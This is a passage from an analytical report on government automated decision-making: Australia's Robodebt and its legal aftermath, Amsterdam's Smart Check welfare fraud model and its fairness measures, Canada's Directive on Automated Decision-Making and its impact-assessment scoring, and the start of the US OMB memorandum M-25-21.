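Ministers could also have stopped the scheme. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, knew of the earlier advice that the law would have to change. The Royal Commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the proposal no longer included the need for a law change, a finding he rejects. Later ministers had more warning. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

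Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. Its lower tier rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department accepted each defeat without appealing to the higher tier, which published its decisions, and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not normally publish lower-tier decisions on social security, so others with the same problem were unlikely to know that anyone had won. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions of this kind and that the department bring them to the attention of senior officials.

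The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017. The report criticised the department's letters and service but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful, and the government cited it to defend the scheme. The anti-corruption commission later found that a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Partly for this reason, the Royal Commission recommended a law requiring public servants to help the Ombudsman.

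The lawyers, the tribunal and the Ombudsman could not order the scheme to stop, so they all relied on the departments running it to act when told of problems. Testing the scheme on just a few hundred old files with complete payslips would have exposed the mistake.

### How the scheme ended and what it cost

A court could stop averaging only if a case reached a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department had also claimed about A$2,750 from Deanna Amato and taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the federal government conceded her case, and the court declared the demand invalid because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. About a week earlier, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone.

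The concession also applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz. The settlement gave certain claimants A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Justice Murphy called the affair a massive failure of public administration but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a "conspiracy", SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response* reported.

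The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. The claimants' law firm appealed in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, according to SBS, or an average of A$3,800 each. Attorney-General Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, described the agreement as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. In September 2026 parliament passed a law, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Without the law, the compensation might have reduced people's benefits again. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the litigation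 funder appealed in August over its own payout.

Officials had projected savings of A$1.5 billion. The Royal Commission put the net cost at A$565 million, a figure the Australian Greens cite. The 2026 settlement, which totals A$548.5 million with its other costs, roughly doubles that net cost. The government was both provider and deployer, so nobody had to work out which to sue, but more than six years still passed between Amato's victory and the second settlement.

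### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

A taxpayer named Pintarich wanted a court to hold the tax office to a letter, whereas Amato had wanted a demand set aside. In December 2014 an official entered details of Pintarich's case into a template program, which produced a letter stating that the office would accept about A$839,000, inclusive of interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

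In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The tax office's letter was not a decision because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown what looks like its decision because of what an official did or did not have in mind.

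The majority's test is hard to apply to fully automated decisions, which involve no human mental process. Taken literally, it could let an agency withdraw a favourable letter, and could leave someone who received an unfavourable one unsure whether a court has a decision to review.

Parliament can close this gap by statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission federal legislation, explains that the usual method is a clause treating the system's decision as the decision of a nominated person. That person is usually the minister, a senior official such as the department's secretary, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity. The clause makes someone answerable for every output, though that person may never see the case. This protection is missing when an agency automates its letters under a statute without such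 a clause.

### The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they automate decisions and how the process works. It also said that departments should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's rule within a few minutes. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and ease of use, but did not specify a power to suspend a system.

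The Australian Government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Options for reform of automated decision-making legislation* (2024) opened a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework's stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but the department was still consulting in September.

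Agencies have kept automating decisions. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has set funding levels for older people's care using information that human assessors collect. Some people whose health had deteriorated asked for a new assessment and got a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the result. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review, which is not an error rate but does show how many people could not resolve their concerns with their assessor. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government offered a fix that applies only to "clearly incorrect" results, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

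Automation may go further in disability support, where a 2026 government bill allows computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion, in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate choices that ordinarily need human judgement and make them harder to review. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that even if someone wins an appeal over a support package, the tribunal can only order a new assessment, whose results go back into the same tool. An appeal can therefore correct a wrong input but not a wrong formula, which was the defect in Robodebt.

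Outsiders also have trouble finding out where agencies use automation. iTnews reports that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they used automation, and none published guidelines on how they use it.

### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would turn the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation into binding rules for federal agencies. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliament-tracking site, sets out its main provisions. The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, which is close to the opposite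 of the government's approach to disability support. Like section 35a, it would not itself authorise any automation.

The bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating a significant decision and to apply stronger controls to high-risk uses. Canada's directive similarly ties its safeguards to impact levels. Chaney's policy paper, which preceded the bill, suggests treating a use as high-risk if it greatly affects someone's rights (for example, by cancelling a benefit), is very complex, or has little human oversight. In high-risk cases, a person must be able to override the system.

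The bill would also require agencies to tell people about automated decisions that affect them and to explain those decisions meaningfully. The policy paper proposes reasons in plain English, with a technical explanation on request, and says some AI tools may be unlawful because they cannot provide such explanations. A public register would list the systems in use, and the Ombudsman could review and audit them.

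Chaney's paper covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, whereas the government's mandatory policy, updated in December 2025, applies only to AI. The policy therefore would not have covered Robodebt and, according to Chaney, does not cover the aged care tool.

The duty to explain would probably have done the most against Robodebt, since thousands of recipients could have spotted the averaging themselves. The ban on unlawful automation would have added less, because Robodebt was already unlawful and officials had been advised of this. Ombudsman audits might have found the flaw, but only if the departments had answered truthfully, which they did not in 2017.

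Chaney concedes that rights of review could bring a flood of cases, and suggests that some low-risk decisions may not need them. The legal scholar Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If so, quick and genuine review will need more staff as well as a new statute. Publishing the details of a system could also reveal a supplier's trade secrets or help people game the system, and the policy paper allows narrow exceptions for both.

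Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support her bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". The bill remains before parliament, and OPAX records no vote on it.

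## The Netherlands: a city's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam took many of the precautions that Australia had neglected with Robodebt. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a machine-learning model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Before using it on live applications, officials tested it for bias, disclosed how it worked and asked welfare recipients for advice. They still could not show that it was fair, and the city went back to human screening. The recipients' advisory council had told officials to stop 20 months earlier because it did not think the city should run such an experiment on citizens at all.

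### The scandals behind the project

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents a childcare allowance, used a risk model to help select families for fraud checks. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) describes the model as discriminatory and as one cause of the scandal. Officials' decisions were another cause, since the model helped select families for checks but did not make the accusations.

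A court stopped another national system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), before the childcare scandal brought down the government. SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into people's lives, mainly because nobody outside the government could see or check how the system selected people.

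Cities had similar problems. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud model that was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The city meant Smart Check to be the fair alternative.

### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends any that look suspicious to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, told journalists that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

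The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find errors in more of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

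The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns from past cases how much each input raises or lowers the risk, then combines these contributions into one score. An official can see, for instance, that an applicant's assets raised her score and her housing situation lowered it. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including income, assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model marked an application as "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56.

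Smart Check was a decision-support system. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps that staff took after the system flagged a case. One enforcement officer checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions against automation bias. These steps protected applicants from wrongful refusals, but protected them less from needless investigations, which can be distressing even for those who eventually get their benefits.

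The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These cases gave it no reliable standard of a good decision, because "investigation-worthy" is a judgement, not a legal category like an income limit. The city admitted that its staff had interpreted the label subjectively. If they had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often. The past cases were also unusual, since more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary screening.

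### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of the original model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
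| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate: a larger share of the Dutch applicants the model flagged were wrongly flagged. Northpointe used the counterpart of this rate to defend COMPAS. In both cases, the measures conflict when groups differ in how often the label applies.

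Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This choice means that the burden could be equal between the two groups while a non-Dutch applicant who had filled in everything correctly was still more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, those mistakes would all have fallen on that 40%. The model would then have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7 divided by 40.3), compared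 with 26% of the Dutch applicants in the same position.

### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented the differences by nationality, presumably because other inputs, such as address history, are related to it.

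The team also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they automate. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. In an invented example, 40 of 100 past cases involving people with a Western nationality warranted investigation, compared with 60 of 100 involving people with a non-Western nationality. Developers could count each Western case that warranted investigation as 1.25 cases and each such non-Western case as 0.83, then swap the two weights for the cases that did not. Half of each group's weighted cases would then warrant investigation, which weakens the link the model can learn between signs of a non-Western background and risk. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. The method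 requires nationality data during training, even though nationality is not an input to the finished model.

In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The journalists found the gap for parents, which the city had missed because it had not checked whether the model treated applicants with children differently.

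Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for one attribute at a time would not protect people who belong to several groups. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases are also harder to detect, because smaller groups have fewer past cases to test.

### The pilot

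Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 live applications in a 2023 pilot, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

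The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on cases in which problems were common, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The developers could easily have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports had no similar explanation for the reversed bias, but chance may have contributed to it. If there were 1,600 applicants, half of them women, and the model wrongly flagged 160, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

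The city's own summary is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the municipality's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the bias result, but the journalists' account of performance is easier to check because they published their code and the aggregate figures. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on it to run their tests, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

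Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The article carried by the Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model, but in Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model fully replaced the old screening. If the technical account is right, the city could only compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results, so any claim about which was better is less certain.

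In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and officials could not say with certainty that it met this requirement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

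Unlike Robodebt, which continued through years of criticism, Smart Check ended within months of its pilot. Amsterdam had set a standard that the model could fail to meet, collected the evidence to test it, and given the results to a politician with the power to stop the project. The city's openness probably also helped, because continuing would almost certainly have forced the alderman to defend those results in public.

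### Whether the city should have built it

Officials compared Smart Check with the caseworkers it would replace. Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and Bodaar wanted checks only on people who needed them. The caseworkers also had biases, which are harder to measure and correct than a model's. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by ending the pilot, the city also chose to return to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people.

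The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and interest group representatives that advised the city on welfare policy, compared Smart Check with not scoring people at all. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, and the council still opposed it after two further meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It objected to inputs such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

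The 3% figure is a stronger argument against suspicion in general than against this model. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and 3% commit fraud, more than half of those flagged are innocent of fraud, even if they catch every case. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt, so the figure understates how many useful checks the model could have prompted.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this, but she did not accept it as a reason to automate the process. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in a recipient's life, and the distrust that recipients face. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, and thought there was "too much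 emotion" in the group.

The city responded by removing age and other inputs that the council considered discriminatory and then continued, treating an objection to the project as advice on its design. The *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* from openresearch.amsterdam still present the council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example for other officials. The advice improved the model, but affected people have little influence if they can change the inputs and not the decision to proceed.

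This is a problem of value alignment that better engineering could not have solved. The developers could adjust the model until it satisfied the city's chosen measure, but that measure assessed only how mistakes were distributed, on the assumption that the city should rank applicants by suspicion. The council objected to that aim, so even a perfectly even distribution would not have answered its objection. A large bias would not have proved the council right either, because the city might have been able to correct it.

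The elected city council had a better claim to decide on Smart Check than the Participation Council had to veto it. The Participation Council's members were not elected, and the city must also answer to taxpayers and to national law, which obliges municipalities to enforce the welfare rules. Yet officials told city council members about the project only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considers justified. The city council's agreement in April 2024 made the end of Smart Check final, but the alderman had already stopped it because of the bias.

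De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. It could use data similar to the fraud model's and would also make mistakes, but someone flagged by mistake might get a useless letter instead of a home visit. Amsterdam has since moved some way in this direction with a tool that identifies which requests for relief from municipal taxes qualify. The city has used it since July 2025, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

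### What the city and the state have done since

Bodaar told the journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times.

Shortly before the project ended, the city's audit office recommended that the municipal executive itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive agreed that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. It also promised clearer rules on who must test for bias and when, and a discussion with the city council about how much certainty to demand. These changes would involve elected politicians in such projects earlier than Smart Check did.

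The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), whose notice does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members. The executive appoints them and must expressly consider their advice if it arrives on time, but does not have to follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says is meant to give other people a turn. The new body therefore has no more power to stop a project than the old one had, and it lacks the members who had experience of Smart Check.

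Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in the national Algorithm Register, a government website. An entry can list an algorithm's purpose, data, human review and impact assessments, which is much more than Australian agencies usually publish. But an entry's usefulness depends on the information the agency supplies. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as "out of use" but still states that it selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The entry does not report the pilot's results. The city's list in the register also includes a face-comparison tool for registering people, which is classed as "impactful" and in use, but the field for impact assessments is empty.

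Coverage is uneven too. Open State (2024), a Dutch transparency group, found that ministries had supplied only 4% of the entries. Its longer white paper (Open State, 2024) cites the national audit office's finding that more than a third of the participating organisations did not know whether their AI systems worked as intended. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed freedom of information requests to get the impact assessments and bias analyses of ten municipalities, which it wanted to compare.

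The legal basis for risk profiling is also in dispute. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision. Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the Dutch state's lawyers then advised that using a profile to select someone for an extra check probably counts as one too. No Dutch statute specifically authorised such profiling, so all of it might have been unlawful.

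The Dutch data protection authority took a more permissive view in October 2024, which the government adopted. It advised that public bodies may use risk profiling without a specific statute if they meet five conditions:

- They investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- A person meaningfully reviews the case before the profile has consequences.
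- The profiling has no other significant automatic effects.
- People can find out that it takes place.

Smart Check would have had trouble meeting the condition on discrimination, but even a model that met all five conditions could still face the Participation Council's objection, because none of them requires the profiling to be worth the intrusion. Çapkurt argues that the authority overlooked the further requirements of European human rights law, on which the SyRI judgment rested. Under Article 8, a court can consider whether an intrusion into private life is proportionate to its purpose, even when the model treats every group alike.

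## Canada and the United States: directives for the government's own systems

Amsterdam worked out the rules for Smart Check while building the model. Canada's federal departments have had a common procedure for such projects since 2020, and American federal agencies must follow a White House memorandum from April 2025. In both countries, the organisation that wants to use a system also judges how much harm the system could do, and that judgement determines which safeguards the organisation must provide.

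### Which systems Canada covers

Canada's procedure is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for the government, introduced in 2019. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive defines an "automated decision system" as any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Even a system that only summarises a file counts if an officer sees the summary while deciding. The definition therefore includes Canada's visa triage system, although officers make every final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that it may also extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

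The guide treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. Pilots are also within the directive if they affect real people.

Some of the gaps in the directive's coverage are large. The statute that created the Canada Revenue Agency puts it outside the directive. Button, a company that builds digital services for governments, describes the agency as one of the country's largest users of automated decision software. The directive also doesn't cover national security systems, though the government wants departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. It covers systems from before April 2020 only once a department changes them significantly. Departments can also ask a central review board for an exception to a particular requirement.

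The directive does not apply to software that only performs calculations or applies straightforward criteria from the law, such as a minimum age of 18. Robodebt shows the risk in this exclusion, because Australian officials could have described income averaging as just a calculation. A department that misreads its own statute may therefore wrongly conclude that the directive does not apply. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers while a project is still a concept, and the lawyers might catch such a mistake, but the Australian departments also had legal advice and went ahead.

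### A questionnaire that sets the safeguards

A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, when it starts designing a system. It must complete the assessment again and publish the results before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version assigns points to the answers to 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The table shows the six areas of risk, with invented scores for a model that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit.

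| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 (55%) |

A score of up to 25% puts a system at level I (little or no impact). Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The example is therefore at level III.

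The data questions carry slightly more weight than the questions about impact. A system with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, and zero in every other area, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only level II. No real system would score zero in all the other areas, but one that uses simple technology and little personal data could make very harmful decisions without reaching level III.

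Not knowing the answer to a question can also lower a department's score, because the instructions require it to select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it has the opposite effect for the risk questions, where a team that never looked into a danger gets the same score as one that looked and found none.

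### What each level requires

The Treasury Board last revised the directive on 24 June 2025. The table gives the main requirements from the consultation draft for that revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024). The Government of Canada's January 2025 guide to peer review also includes the minimum of one expert at levels II and III.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
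|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs people to the published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
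| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior official in a department and ranks above an assistant deputy minister. The rule on human decisions is unchanged from the 2023 version, and Button's account of the revised directive confirms this. Accounts of the approval rule for level II systems differ. The 2023 version required no special approval, the draft required approval from an assistant deputy minister, and Button reports that deputy ministers must now authorise these systems personally.

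The individual reasons are probably the most useful safeguard for the person concerned. They must cover the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. With those reasons, the housing applicant in the earlier example could have spotted the 90-euro mistake. At level I, she would have received only a general description of the system, which would not have revealed the mistake.

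The draft also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. A duty like this would at least have made Robodebt's managers review their tribunal defeats as a whole. Before launch, a department would have to send the Treasury Board Secretariat, the board's administrative office, a summary of how the system meets the directive.

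The draft was weaker than the previous text in other respects. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for secret data and other protected information. Its section on the consequences of non-compliance allowed the Treasury Board to use any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The draft dropped both the source code requirement and the section on non-compliance, though the Act still applies to departments.

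### How mitigation can remove the human decision

The 41 mitigation questions have a maximum score of 77. A department that earns at least 80% of those points, which in practice means 62, may deduct 15% from its risk score. For the disability benefit model, the calculation is:

93 × 0.85 = 79.05 points, and 79.05 / 169 = 46.8%

The model falls from level III to level II, so a human no longer has to make the final decision. (If the rule meant subtracting 15 percentage points, the result would be 40%, which is also level II.) With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the model would have stayed at 55%, and a human would have had to make every final decision. The same reduction can move a raw score between 51% and about 58% down to level II, and one between 76% and about 88% from level IV to level III, where the department no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

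The idea behind the deduction is sensible, since a well-protected system does less damage and departments should have a reason to protect it. But the points come from a mixture of measures, including consultations, data quality, privacy, audit trails and an appeals process. Privacy work is valuable, but it does nothing to stop a wrong refusal. A department can use points from such measures to remove the person who might have noticed the mistake.

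That person may not have noticed it anyway. The American bail trial and Green's review of oversight policies give little reason to think that human approval makes a poor system safe. At level II, staff must still be able to override the system, and a department might reasonably prefer good appeals to a caseworker who approves everything. But a choice this important should probably not depend on one point in a questionnaire. Under Germany's section 35a, the test is whether the decision involves discretion, while Canada allows a discretionary decision to be made without a human if the total score is low enough.

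### What departments have published

Departments do publish assessments, and some update them. According to the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal, the immigration department released an assessment in November 2025 for a model that helps assess applications to extend study permits, and modified the record in March 2026. The border agency's entry for Remote Reporting, a smartphone application with facial recognition, first appeared in November 2024 and was changed in February 2026.

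The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that manages employment insurance workload give a risk score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29. On the current scale, the risk score would be about 18%, well within level I. The file lists neither peer review nor notice among the model's requirements, in line with the rules for level I before the revision. So no outside expert had to examine the answers that placed the model at level I. A department that scores a system too low can therefore avoid the review most likely to find the error.

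It is hard to tell how many assessments are missing. In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, an early version meant to gather feedback. Officials assembled the register from published assessments, freedom of information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. They probably had no complete list of their own, since they relied partly on what journalists, members of parliament and the public had asked for.

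Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% are for internal use. These systems can still affect the public, since an officer who decides visa applications is an internal user. The entries describe technical capabilities and efficiency gains but leave out much about the discretion and training of the staff who use the systems, and how they handle uncertain results. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability", because a citizen can learn that a system exists but not how to challenge it. The study covered only the register's text, so it does not show whether the institutions lack training or review.

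Many of the 409 systems play no part in decisions about individuals and do not need an assessment, so subtracting the published assessments from 409 does not give the number missing. According to AI Today's summary of an article in the *Hill Times*, an Ottawa newspaper, hundreds of systems still needed assessments shortly before the 2026 deadline. The summary gives no source for the figure, so this is weak evidence. The deadline comes from the revised directive. Button reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into line with it.

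### The American memorandum

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies. Its director set them out on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and ML Strategies (2025) notes that it uses a single category, high-impact AI, instead of several levels of risk.

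AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. This applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" condition, including deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, and predicting reoffending for bail or sentencing. State and county courts are not federal agencies, so the memorandum does not affect the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin.

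Two parts of this definition leave out systems that Canada would include. The first is the "principal basis" requirement, because an agency can argue that a score was only one factor among several. Judging that argument will be as hard as it was in Wisconsin to distinguish considering a score from relying on it. The second is the definition of AI, which excludes software that follows only rules written by humans, so an American version of Robodebt could run without any of the memorandum's safeguards.

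For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can send it test cases and examine the answers.
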